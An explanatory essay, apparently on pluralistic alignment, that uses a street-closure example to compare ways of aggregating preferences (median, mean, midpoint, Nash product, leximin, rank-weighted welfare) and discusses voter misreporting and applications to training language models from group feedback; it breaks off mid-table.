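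For the original street, −0.033 is therefore the better figure if Ana and Chloe disagree about what would happen to the same people. If their scores differ because Ana lives on the street and would gain more safety, +0.007 is better, because averaging their scores would discard a real difference. The town can't tell which is the case from six numbers, so it would have to ask the residents for their reasons.

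People may also agree on the facts but disagree about what a value means. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, imagine two people who both put security first. One wants widespread gun ownership for self-defence, and the other wants strict gun control to reduce violence. Suppose they score looser gun laws at +1 and −1 for security, and 0 for every other value. Combining their scores value by value gives a group that puts security first but is indifferent about guns, although neither person is. Methods that fit one consensus value system to a whole group can have the same problem.

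Working person by person at least keeps the disagreement visible until the last step. If the first person gives security a weight of 0.9 and a score of +1, and the second gives it a weight of 0.6 and a score of −1, their overall scores are +0.9 and −0.6, with a mean of +0.15. Averaging the weights and scores separately and then multiplying them gives 0.

Abia and colleagues suggest several remedies. A group could combine only those values that people interpret similarly, but then the consensus would leave out the value that both people consider most important. It could form a separate consensus for each cluster of people who share an interpretation, but then a government still wouldn't know which gun law to pass. Or it could split security into private security and public security.

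Splitting the value works well in this example. Both people could accept that looser gun laws score +1 for private security and −1 for public security. The first person would give private security a weight of 0.9, and the second would give public security a weight of 0.6. The average weights are 0.45 and 0.30, so the value-by-value result is 0.45 − 0.30 = +0.15. Averaging person by person gives the same result because the two people now disagree only about weights. But someone has to notice that the two people mean different things by security before asking them for scores.

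## Choosing the consensus closest to everyone: median, mean and midpoint

The residents' overall scores for closing the street are +0.40 for Ana, −0.10 for Ben and −0.40 for Chloe. Instead of adding these up, the town could look for the single score that is closest to all three. For any number $p$ of at least 1, it can choose the score $t$ that minimises

$$\sum_i |t-s_i|^p .$$

We can picture each resident pulling $t$ towards their own score. If $p=1$, everyone pulls equally hard however far they are from $t$, so $t$ settles at the median, where as many people pull one way as the other. If $p=2$, each person's pull is proportional to their distance from $t$, so $t$ settles at the mean. As $p$ rises further, the people furthest away pull so much harder than everyone else that $t$ approaches the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores.

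| | Score | Total distance | Total squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | −0.100 | **0.80** | 0.340 | 0.50 |
| Mean | −0.033 | 0.87 | **0.327** | 0.43 |
| Midpoint | 0 | 0.90 | 0.330 | **0.40** |

The median and the mean keep the street open, and the midpoint gives a tie. On this view, choosing the mean treats a result twice as far from someone's score as four times as bad, and it isn't obvious why that should be right. Dietrich and List (2026) mention a simpler argument for the median in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. With an odd number of people, the median is the only score that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low.

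### Exaggeration

Suppose Ana reports +1 on both values instead of +0.9 and −0.1. The mean rises to +0.167 and the midpoint to +0.30, so the street closes under either rule. The median stays at −0.10 because Ana was already above it, and raising her score doesn't change who is in the middle. She could move the median only by reporting a score below −0.10, which would lower it.

The median also avoids part of the problem of scale. When Chloe halved her scores, the mean changed sign, but the median would have stayed at −0.10. Multiplying anyone's scores by a positive number never changes their sign, so with an odd number of residents, the median falls on the side of closing the street exactly when most of their scores do.

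This resistance to exaggeration is also the median's main weakness, because Ana's rating would have just as little effect if closing the street really were worth +1 to her.

Ignoring extremes is easier to defend when the scores are estimates of a fact. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 visitors to a country fair had guessed the weight of an ox, with a median guess of 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198. One guess of a million pounds would have raised the mean by more than 1,200 pounds and hardly affected the median. Dietrich and List prove that the median becomes more reliable as a group grows if people are equally good at estimating, make independent errors, and each have a less than even chance of guessing too high and a less than even chance of guessing too low. Errors aren't independent if, for example, the residents have all read the same misleading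 leaflet.

### Moulin's theorem

The economist Hervé Moulin worked out in 1980 which rules never reward misreporting when the options lie on a line, like possible speed limits. He assumed preferences are single-peaked, so each person has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction. As *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) states the theorem, a rule for $n$ people is anonymous, Pareto-optimal and proof against misreporting exactly when it takes the median of their $n$ favourite points and $n-1$ other points fixed in advance, often called phantom voters.

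Three residents need two phantoms. Phantoms at −1 and +1 cancel out, leaving the ordinary median. Evenly spaced phantoms, at −1/3 and +1/3, make the rule behave more like the mean. For example, if two residents report +1 and one reports −1, the ordinary median is +1, but the evenly spaced phantoms lower the result to +1/3, the same as the mean. With the residents' actual scores, the result is still −0.10, and Ana still gains nothing by exaggerating. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) shows that even spacing gives the highest expected welfare of any rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting, if people's losses grow with the square of the distance between the result and their favourite point, and those points are equally likely to be anywhere on the line.

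The theorem doesn't cover the town's choice between the open street, weekend closing and full closure, because Chloe's preferences aren't single-peaked. She likes the open street best and weekend closing, the middle option, least. If the town took the median of the residents' favourites, it would choose weekend closing. She could get full closure instead, which she slightly prefers, by claiming it was her favourite. Putting the options in a different order wouldn't help, because each of the three is somebody's worst, and the middle option can't be anyone's worst if everyone's preferences are single-peaked.

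To be sure her lie would work, Chloe has to know what both others have reported. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) finds that with an odd number of voters, $n$, a voter must know at least $(n+1)/2$ of the other reports to manipulate the median safely. In a group of 101, that means 51 of the other 100.

### Medians that form a cycle

If the town instead took the median score for each pair of options, the results would form a cycle. With the residents' utilities, the median score is +0.10 for going from the open street to weekend closing, +0.05 for going from weekend closing to full closure, and +0.10 for going from full closure back to the open street, so each step seems to be an improvement. The midpoints are inconsistent too. They rank the open street above weekend closing and weekend closing above full closure, but rate the open street and full closure as equally good.

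The options can be ranked by median utility, but the ranking depends on which option is set to 0 for everyone. Weekend closing wins if the open street is set to 0, the open street wins if full closure is set to 0, and full closure wins if weekend closing is set to 0. The mean gives the same ranking in all three cases.

Dietrich and List study this problem for any judgements that constrain one another. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total is the product of their other two figures, but this relationship doesn't hold for the medians or the means of the experts' estimates. The mean works for the town because the town's scores are linked by addition instead of multiplication.

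They prove that when three or more judgements are linked in this way, no rule can do all of the following: accept any consistent individual judgements, always give a consistent result, treat people alike, treat competing positions alike, and never reward misreporting. Additive scores for three options are linked in this way, so no rule the town chooses can meet all five conditions. The mean gives consistent scores, but people can gain by exaggerating. The median resists exaggeration but can produce cycles.

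### Distances in several dimensions

With two values, each resident's scores are a point on a plane, with Ana at (+0.9, −0.1). One counterpart of the median is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to everyone. Kim and Roush showed in 1984 that people can sometimes bring it closer to their own point by misreporting. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021), El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that there is no upper limit on how many times closer they can bring it, although large gains require unusual arrangements of votes. The geometric median is still much more robust than the mean. If there is no limit on what people can report, one person can move the mean anywhere, but even a large minority acting together can move the geometric median only a limited distance.

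The town could also take the median for each value separately, which gives +0.2 for safety and −0.4 for freedom. Their average is −0.10, the same as the median of the overall scores. If all residents want the result to be as close as possible to their own point, none can gain by misreporting it. Chan, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost*, calculate how much distance this method adds. On a plane, the total distance is never more than about 1.41 times the smallest possible, and the largest distance is never more than twice the smallest possible. No other deterministic, anonymous rule that prevents residents from gaining by misreporting has better guarantees.

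Using chance can improve on this. Chan and colleagues analyse a rule that picks the mean half the time and otherwise picks one person's reported point at random. If Ana raises her overall score from +0.40 to +1, the mean moves 0.20 closer to what she wants, and the town uses the mean with probability one-half, so she expects to gain 0.10. But there is a one-in-six chance that the town picks her report, which is now 0.60 away from her true view, so she also expects to lose 0.10 and gains nothing overall by exaggerating. This assumes she cares how close the town's score is to hers. If she only wants the street closed, she still has reason to exaggerate.

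### What people report under averaging

If the town uses the ordinary mean, residents have good reason to exaggerate. Renault and Trannoy, in *Protecting Minorities through Voting Rules*, find that voters typically take extreme positions under this rule. Suppose each resident wants the town's score to be as close as possible to their own. Ana then reports +1 and Chloe reports −1. Ben reports −0.30, which brings the mean to −0.10, the score he wants. Nobody can bring the mean closer to their own score by changing only their own report.

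*Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (2005) shows that when people vote strategically under the average rule, the outcome follows a median formula. If everyone has equal weight, the outcome is the median with evenly spaced phantom voters, so a group could get the same result from honest reports by using that rule from the start. This outcome can be better for minorities than an ordinary median. If six people out of ten want +1 and four want −1, the median is +1 but the mean is +0.2.

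Laboratory evidence partly supports these predictions. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), participants divided a fixed budget among several projects. Under the mean, they voted as the theory predicts when their best strategy was easy to see. Results were mixed under a median rule adjusted so that the amounts added up to the budget.

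The median also has a strategic problem, because honest reporting isn't its only stable outcome. If all three residents report +1, none of them can move the median alone, even if they would all prefer −0.5. In *Voting over Resource Allocation*, Rollmann notes that the mean has only one stable outcome and that no alternative is better for everyone, but shows that this holds only when people decide a single quantity.

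### A consensus on energy policy and religion

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, use this family of rules to combine whole value systems. They look for one consensus on how each option relates to each value and another on how much priority each value has. In both cases they minimise

$$\Big[\sum_i\sum_j w_i\,|T_i[j]-T_S[j]|^p\Big]^{1/p},$$

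where $T_i[j]$ is person $i$'s entry for item $j$, $T_S[j]$ is the consensus entry and $w_i$ is the person's weight. They prove that $p=2$ gives the weighted mean, and use a regression algorithm to find the consensus for other values of $p$. Because they combine readings and priorities separately, the result can overrule a unanimous group, as happened with Ana and Ben's views on removing the kerbs.

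Their first data set comes from a 2020 consultation in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Residents divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. An algorithm used 795 people's answers to estimate how each person ranked five values and which values they considered relevant to each policy. The table gives each value's average or consensus position, where 1 is the highest rank.

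| $p$ | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The midpoint makes all five values equal. This will happen in almost any large and varied group, because for each value it takes only one person who ranks it first and another who ranks it last.

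For the links between values and policies, only the mean was informative. The algorithm most often linked leadership to the policy of letting the municipality take charge, and it found this link for 45.2 per cent of people. Since no link had a majority, the median consensus was that no value was relevant to any policy. The midpoint consensus was that every value was half relevant to every policy.

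The second data set covers 34 countries in the European Values Study. Lera-Leri and colleagues set each country's weight on religiosity to the share of its people who considered religion important, and gave the remaining weight to a value they called permissiveness. The consensus weight on religiosity depended on $p$ and on whether larger countries counted for more.

| $p$ | Countries weighted equally | Weighted by population |
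|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With population weights, permissiveness comes first when $p$ is 1 or 2, and religiosity comes first when $p$ is 3 or more. The midpoint of 0.58 is halfway between Georgia, at 0.94, and the Czech Republic, at 0.22. Population doesn't affect it, and the other 32 countries could change their answers to anything between those two values without moving it. The choice of $p$ also affects judgements about particular issues. With population weights, non-religious people's consensus on whether same-sex couples make equally good parents falls from +0.187 at $p=1$ to −0.077 at the midpoint, on a scale from −1 to 1.

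A higher $p$ reduces the largest disagreement with the consensus but increases the average disagreement. In the Dutch rankings, moving from the median to the midpoint reduced the largest gap from 3 places to 2 and raised the average gap by 8 per cent. For the links between values and policies, the largest gap fell from 1 to 0.5, but the average gap rose from about 0.09 to 0.5. Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the consensus changes with $p$ before choosing one. Plotting helps them understand the data, but it also lets them choose whichever $p$ gives the answer they want.

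They call $p=1$ "utilitarian" and describe it as maximising utility, but it minimises the total distance from people's views, which is different from maximising their total welfare. Suppose closing the street would raise Ana's welfare by 0.9 and lower Ben's and Chloe's by 0.1 each. Total welfare would rise by 0.7, but the median score is −0.1. Minimising distance maximises welfare only if each person's welfare falls in proportion to the consensus's distance from their view, at the same rate for everyone. Their name for the midpoint, "egalitarian", can also mislead. The midpoint helps whoever disagrees most with the consensus, who may be the richest person in town, whereas a maximin rule helps whoever has the lowest welfare.

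Abia and colleagues suggest a high $p$ to protect minorities, such as people who need ramps instead of stairs, and a moderate $p$ to correct for low participation by poorer residents. But raising $p$ gives more influence to anyone with unusual opinions. A few people with extreme views about parking would benefit as much as wheelchair users, and poorer residents with ordinary opinions wouldn't benefit at all. Survey weights are a more direct way to correct for low participation.

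### Several agreements instead of one

If half a town scores a plan at +0.8 and the other half at −0.8, the mean and the midpoint are both 0, which is nobody's view. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, address this by letting people form several agreements. Each person has limits on how far they will move from their own interpretations of the values and from the weights they give them. The procedure links people who are within each other's limits. In each round, people move a little towards those they are linked to, while their original views pull them back. Links break if views become too far apart, and new links can form. Eventually each connected group settles on a shared value system.

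The agreement maximises the group's total utility, but utility here again measures closeness to people's original views. If person $i$ gives a value the weight $\omega_i$ and scores an option at $x_i$ on that value, a group score of $x$ contributes

$$-\left(\frac{x-x_i}{1-\omega_i}\right)^2$$

to their utility. Because the distance is squared, the agreed score is a weighted mean, and people have more influence on the values they care about most. In one example, four friends rate the safety of travelling by private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1, and give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. If they formed one group, they would agree on about 3.06 instead of the simple mean of 3.5, with the second friend having about half the influence. The formula can be very unequal, since someone who gives a value a weight of 0.9 has 25 times as much influence on its scores as someone who gives it 0.5. Members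 can also still gain by exaggerating, as long as they stay within the others' limits.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the same consultation and survey, but with slightly larger samples of 876 people and 36 countries. Nobody had stated how far they were willing to move, so the researchers gave everyone the same limits, based on the distances between pairs of participants.

| Limit | Dutch groups | European groups |
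|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile of distances | 3 | 1 |

At the median distance, the European countries split into two groups. The mainly eastern group, which included Italy and Portugal, leaned towards religiosity, and the mainly western group leaned towards permissiveness. The eight Dutch groups ranked the policies very differently, with one group putting "becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands" first and another putting it last.

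Tighter limits gave more people high utilities, and the method left fewer people with very low utilities than Lera-Leri and colleagues' method did at $p=1$. Part of this improvement is automatic, because smaller groups can always agree on something closer to their members' views. A fairer test would apply both methods to the same groups. Measuring utility by squared distance also puts the median at a disadvantage, and the comparison covered only $p=1$ and the midpoint, not $p=2$.

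Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different policies in different areas if each area mostly contained people from one group. A town with a single street would still have to combine the groups. Suppose each resident links only with people whose overall scores are within 0.35 of their own, and each group settles on its simple mean. Ben and Chloe agree on −0.25, and Ana stays alone at +0.40. Counting the two groups equally gives +0.075 and closes the street, while weighting them by size gives −0.033, as before, and keeps it open.

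## Welfare functions that count how benefits are distributed

The mean, the median and the midpoint of the residents' scores all depend on how much each person would gain or lose. A town that wants to help its worst-off residents also has to know how well off each resident is now, which the scores don't measure.

Suppose we put each resident's welfare on a scale from 0 (a very bad situation) to 1 (a very good one). The overall scores of +0.40, −0.10 and −0.40 are compatible with many different welfare levels. While the street is open, Ana is the worst off of the three in the first case below and the best off in the second.

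| | Case 1: open | Case 1: closed | Case 2: open | Case 2: closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chloe | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Mean** | **0.500** | 0.467 | **0.533** | 0.500 |
| **Product** | 0.080 | **0.096** | **0.150** | 0.040 |
| **Minimum** | 0.2 | **0.4** | **0.5** | 0.1 |

Closing the street lowers the mean by 0.033 in both cases, so under the mean it stays open. Under either the product or the minimum, it closes in the first case and stays open in the second.

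The town also has to decide whether the levels describe how well the street serves each person or each person's welfare as a whole. Ana might be the person this street serves worst and still be the richest person in town. Priority for the worst off makes most sense for welfare as a whole, which is much harder to measure than opinions about a street.

### From the mean to the minimum

One family of welfare functions contains all three rules in the table. For positive levels $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and a number $p$ of at most 1, it ranks options by the power mean

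$$W_p=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The power mean with exponent $p$ is the ordinary mean when $p=1$. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks options in the same order as the product. As $p$ approaches $-\infty$, it approaches the minimum. Economists call this family isoelastic.

A small gain to someone at level $u$ counts in proportion to $u^{p-1}$. With $p=0$, a gain to Ana at 0.2 counts four times as much as the same gain to Chloe at 0.8, and with $p=-1$, 16 times as much. In the first case, the street closes if $p$ is below about 0.43.

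In the second case, the street stays open for every $p$ in the family. The worst-off resident has 0.5 with the street open and 0.1 with it closed. The corresponding totals are 1.0 and 0.5 for the two worst-off residents, and 1.6 and 1.5 for all three. When one option is ahead on all of these comparisons, any rule that counts gains as improvements and never ranks a more unequal distribution of the same total higher will rank that option at least as high as the other.

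*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem that derives this family from six conditions. In the usual version, an option must rank higher if anyone's welfare rises and no one's falls, and the ranking must treat people alike and change smoothly. People whose welfare is the same under two options must not affect the choice between them. Multiplying everyone's welfare by the same factor must not change the ranking. Moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one must never make things worse, as long as the total stays the same and the giver doesn't become the worse off of the two.

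With three or more people, the condition about unaffected people lets us write the ranking as a sum $\sum_i f(u_i)$. The condition about a common factor then limits $f$ to powers and the logarithm. The condition about transfers excludes any exponent $p$ above 1, because such exponents would favour the better off.

### The product and its zero point

The mathematician John Nash arrived at the product in 1950 through a theory of bargaining. In his model, each person has a utility level they would get if talks failed, and the parties choose the option, or lottery over options, with the largest product of gains above those levels. Nash proved that only this solution meets four conditions: no other option is better for everyone, it treats people in symmetrical positions alike, it doesn't depend on the zero or unit of anyone's utility scale, and removing unchosen options doesn't change it.

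We can rank options by the product without a common unit. If we multiply Chloe's levels by ten in the first case, the two products become 0.80 and 0.96, and closing still wins. Zhong and colleagues note that no other member of the family has this property. For any other $p$, multiplying Chloe's levels by $k$ multiplies her term in the sum by $k^p$, which changes her weight. The product gives the same ranking as the sum of logarithms, and multiplying her levels by $k$ adds the same constant to that sum for every option. The mean is the only member of the family whose ranking stays the same when anyone's zero changes.

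The product therefore appeals to anyone who doubts that we can say how many of Ana's points equal one of Chloe's. But somebody still has to decide what a level of 0 means for each resident, and a small shift in that zero point can change the decision. If Ana's levels in the first case were 0.27 and 0.67 instead of 0.20 and 0.60, her gain from closing the street would be the same, but the products would be 0.1080 with the street open and 0.1072 with it closed, so it would stay open.

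Adding 1 to everybody's levels also reverses the result, with products of 3.24 for the open street and 3.14 for the closed one. As the added constant grows, the product comes closer to ranking options by their totals, because ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the sum of logarithms, and the logarithm is almost straight far from zero. A town whose scale has an arbitrary zero could therefore use the product and get nearly the same results as with the mean.

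If one person's welfare is 0, the product is 0 however well everyone else does. Negative levels also make the product unreliable, as they did with Montes and Sierra's scores for equality and fairness.

In Nash's bargaining problem, the natural zero is what happens without an agreement. Suppose the street stays open unless all the residents agree to close it. Closing it would benefit Ana and harm the others, so the others would refuse. The result is the same in both cases because gains and losses measured from the present situation don't show who is badly off. Setting zero at a particular quality of life would preserve that information, but people would have to agree on what that level is.

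When a group can choose by lottery, maximising the product also protects subgroups in proportion to their size. Suppose six of ten people want a street closed and four want it open, and each gets 1 from their preferred outcome and 0 from the other. Maximising the mean closes the street for certain. Maximising the minimum closes it with probability 0.5, and maximising the product closes it with probability 0.6, which matches the majority's share of the group. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) relies on a general result of this kind. Under the lottery that maximises the product, no subgroup could make some of its members better off and none worse off by using only a share of the probability proportional to its size. Here, the four could use their 40 per cent to keep the street open with probability 0.4, which they already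 have.

### Putting the worst off first

Maximin ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off person. It treats welfare levels of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 as equally good as 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, which violates the strong Pareto condition. Leximin corrects this by comparing the second worst-off people when the worst-off are tied, and so on up.

A condition from the economist Peter Hammond's work in the 1970s, together with anonymity, the strong Pareto condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives, singles out leximin. Hammond's condition applies when a choice affects only two people, they want different options, and the same person is worse off than the other under either option. The group must then side with the worse-off person, however little that person gains and however much the other loses.

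In the first case, the open street's levels are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. By Hammond's condition, levels of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.8 are at least as good, although the second person loses more than the first gains. By the same condition, 0.38, 0.35 and 0.5 are at least as good as those. The closed street's levels, from lowest to highest, are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and each is higher than the corresponding level in 0.35, 0.38 and 0.5. By anonymity and the Pareto condition, closing the street is therefore better than leaving it open.

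Leximin doesn't require units, but unlike the product, it requires us to judge whether Ana at 0.4 is better or worse off than Chloe at 0.5.

### Weights by rank

Another approach keeps the weighted average but gives larger weights to people lower down. Let $u_{(1)}$ be the lowest level, $u_{(2)}$ the next lowest, and so on. A generalised Gini function, named after the Gini index, ranks options by

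$$W=\sum_i w_i\,u_{(i)},\qquad w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge w_n .$$

*Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest weight to the worst-off person, makes each later weight a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the one before, and scales the weights to add up to 1. With $\rho=1$ all the weights are equal and the result is the mean. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the result approaches the minimum. For any $\rho$ in between, raising anyone's level raises the result, and so does a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one that narrows the gap between them without changing the total.

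With $\rho=0.5$, the three residents' weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. In the first case, the open street scores 0.371 and the closed street 0.429, so the street closes. In the second case, the scores are 0.514 and 0.314, so the street stays open. The street would also stay open in the first case if $\rho$ were above about 0.78.

Adding the same constant to everyone's levels doesn't change these comparisons, so this rule, unlike the product, doesn't depend on where the common zero is set. But it requires comparable levels to rank people, and comparable units to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

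It also lets unaffected people change the decision, which no power mean does. Suppose a plan raises Ana from 0.3 to 0.4 and lowers Chloe from 0.9 to 0.6, while Ben's level stays the same. With $\rho=0.5$, the town rejects the plan if Ben is at 1, because Chloe loses three times what Ana gains and Ana has only twice Chloe's weight. If Ben is at 0.5, he ranks between them, so Ana has four times Chloe's weight and the town accepts the plan.

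Adachi and colleagues think choosing one number is far simpler than choosing a whole function, but the number's effect depends on the size of the group. In a town of 1,000 people, a $\rho$ of 0.5 gives the ten worst-off residents 99.9 per cent of the weight. In a group of three, the same $\rho$ gives the worst-off person 57 per cent. To give the worst-off third of the town that share, $\rho$ would have to be about 0.998. The weights in Harsanyi's theorem belong to particular people and stay the same when their ranks change, although Adachi and colleagues present the rule as one of the weighted sums that the theorem supports.

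### Levelling down

In the 1990s, the philosopher Derek Parfit pressed a well-known objection to valuing equality. If inequality is bad in itself, then making the better off worse off is an improvement in at least one respect, even if it helps nobody. If some people in a population are blind, blinding everyone else would make the population more equal, but many people think there would be nothing good about that.

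Some welfare functions have this problem in their overall verdicts too. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, test a rule that rewards total benefit and subtracts a penalty for gaps between groups. For three people with equal weight, we can write it as

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{mean}-\alpha\times\text{average gap between pairs}.$$

In the first case, with the street open, the mean is 0.5 and the average gap is 0.4. If Chloe fell from 0.8 to 0.5 and nobody else's level changed, the mean would be 0.4 and the average gap 0.2. With $\alpha=0.5$ the score would rise from 0.05 to 0.10, so harming Chloe counts as an improvement under this rule even though nobody benefits. When the rule is written as a sum of levels weighted by rank, the best-off person's weight is $(1-3\alpha)/3$, which is negative when $\alpha$ exceeds one-third.

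Power means, leximin and generalised Gini functions with positive weights never rank a levelled-down outcome above the original, because they satisfy the Pareto condition. Maximin can rank the two equally.

Parfit suggested giving priority to the worse off instead of valuing equality. On this view, a benefit to Ana matters more because her level is low, and it would matter just as much if nobody else existed. The power means with $p$ below 1 fit this view, since each person's contribution depends only on their own level. Generalised Gini functions fit it badly, because the value of Ana's gain also depends on Ben's position. Other philosophers, including Larry Temkin, accept that levelling down is better in one respect and deny that this is absurd. Temkin argues that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, for example if the wicked fare better than saints. Someone who agrees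 can value equality and still oppose levelling down overall.

### Small gains and large losses

Leximin favors raising Ana from 0.20 to 0.21 even if a thousand people fall from 0.8 to 0.3 as a result. In a medical example Harsanyi gave in 1975, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. A rule that always puts the worst off first gives the drug to the patient with cancer.

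Rawls had already written that maximin was meant for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale choices such as how a doctor treats patients. He thought improving the worst position in those institutions would usually improve others too. Harsanyi replied that it would be strange for a fundamental moral principle to stop applying below a certain group size. Even if Rawls is right, his defence doesn't support a town that wants to use maximin to make a decision about a street.

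Defenders of the worst off can also point to the opposite problem. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers. If we add up welfare, the enjoyment of enough viewers outweighs his pain, but Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching.

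Power means fall between these positions. Suppose Ana falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and some other people rise from 0.80 to 0.81. The mean rises if there are at least 11 of them, the product if there are at least 56, and the power mean with $p=-1$ if there are at least 325. The minimum never rises. Choosing $p$ sets how many of these small gains outweigh Ana's loss, and no choice removes both objections. Someone convinced by Scanlon will reject 325 as well as 11, while someone convinced by Harsanyi may find 325 too high.

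### Which compromise people prefer

Moore and colleagues tested whether people favour the sum or the product. They told American participants that a local health department wanted advice, and asked which of three proposals was the best compromise between three equally large groups. The proposals would shorten waiting times, shorten journeys, lengthen lives or reduce costs, by 1, 51 or 101 units for each group.

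In one scenario, a proposal saves the three groups $1, $101 and $101 on an average medical visit, and another saves each group $51. The first has the larger sum, $203 against $153, but the second has the larger product, about 133,000 against 10,000.

Each condition had 102 participants. Some saw only the numbers, while others also saw a chart in which the largest area showed the largest sum, a chart in which the largest volume showed the largest product, or both. Participants made the following choices when the rules disagreed.

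| | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Figures only | 54% | 17% |
| With charts | 67–76% | 11–18% |

Random guessing would give 33 per cent for each. Participants favoured the product even when the only chart they saw was designed to show the sum. The result without charts is less reliable, because only 42 per cent chose the best proposal when both rules agreed on it, compared with 64 to 76 per cent with charts.

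The participants also preferred the product to the minimum. This fits earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues and by Bruner, who found that people chose a larger total over a higher minimum. At every setting of $\alpha$ where the product and the rule that penalises gaps disagreed, participants preferred the product. This result is less impressive at high settings, where the penalty can favour levelling down.

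However, the figures were improvements in welfare, and participants didn't know how well off the groups already were. Their answers may show a preference for equal gains rather than for the highest product of welfare levels. If we add 30 to every figure in the example to represent what each group already had, the unequal proposal has the highest product as well as the highest total. The experiment is good evidence that people often reject the largest total gain, but it doesn't establish which function of welfare levels they would use instead.

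The choice between sum and product doesn't always matter. The two gave different results in 0.8 per cent of the scenarios Moore and colleagues could build from the figures 1, 51 and 101, and in about 17 per cent when the figures could be anything from 1 to 101. The rate was 15 per cent in a large collection of moral dilemmas with values for and against each action, and 0.7 per cent in data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should save. Moore and colleagues regard these rates as rough because they depend heavily on how one turns each case into numbers.

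### Learning welfare from comparisons

Zhong and colleagues apply three of these rules to training from human feedback. They record which party, a person or a group, made each comparison between two responses. They then estimate each party's utilities separately and choose one policy for everyone by the mean, product or minimum of those utilities.

Their opening example has two equally large groups. One gives responses A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons show no difference between the three. If each group's utilities are estimated separately, the product and the minimum both rank B highest, since it gives each group 0.5. The mean is still 0.5 for every response, so it doesn't separate them.

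Estimating utilities from limited data leads to mistakes, and one might expect these to do more damage under the minimum, where a single party can decide the result. Zhong and colleagues prove the same form of guarantee for all three rules. With high probability, the welfare lost is at most a constant times

$$C\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of parties, $n$ the number of comparisons from each, and $\delta$ the probability that the guarantee fails. Each response has $d$ features, but the parties' preferences vary along only $r$ shared dimensions, so comparisons from one party help in estimating another's utilities. $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. The best policy depends on the welfare function, so the actual losses may differ, but the guaranteed bound on the loss shrinks at the same rate for each welfare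 function as data accumulate.

The zero point is a bigger problem, because comparisons reveal only differences in utility. Zhong and colleagues therefore add a constant large enough to make every level positive, and they acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies. Comparison data cannot show which constant is right, and a very large one makes the product behave like the mean.

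Adding a fixed constant also removes the product's main advantage. Zhong and colleagues favour the product because nobody can dominate it by having a larger scale. Suppose a policy changes Ana's utility from 0 to 0.3 and Chloe's from 0 to −0.2. If the constant is 1, the product rises from 1 to 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, so the policy counts as an improvement. If we double Chloe's utilities before adding the constant, the product falls from 1 to 1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78. Chloe's scale now affects the result because doubling her utility no longer doubles the number she contributes to the product.

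In simulations, 24 parties fell into three groups with different preferences, and half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. Policies chosen to maximise the product came closer to the best possible product than policies trained on pooled comparisons did. They also did better on the mean and the minimum. These results support keeping the parties' data separate, but they can't show which welfare function to use, because the simulations never trained a policy to maximise the mean or the minimum.

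### Writing for the least satisfied person

Blair and Larson use the minimum to write consensus statements. They give a language model one participant's opinion and ask it to write on that person's behalf. They then use the probability the model assigns to a proposed statement as that person's score for it. Their method builds a statement piece by piece, keeping the four most promising drafts at each step, and looks for the statement with the highest minimum score across participants.

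They tested this on three issues, with three runs each, and recorded the highest perplexity among the participants. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability.

| Method | Average highest perplexity |
|---|---|
| Search keeping four drafts | **2.87** |
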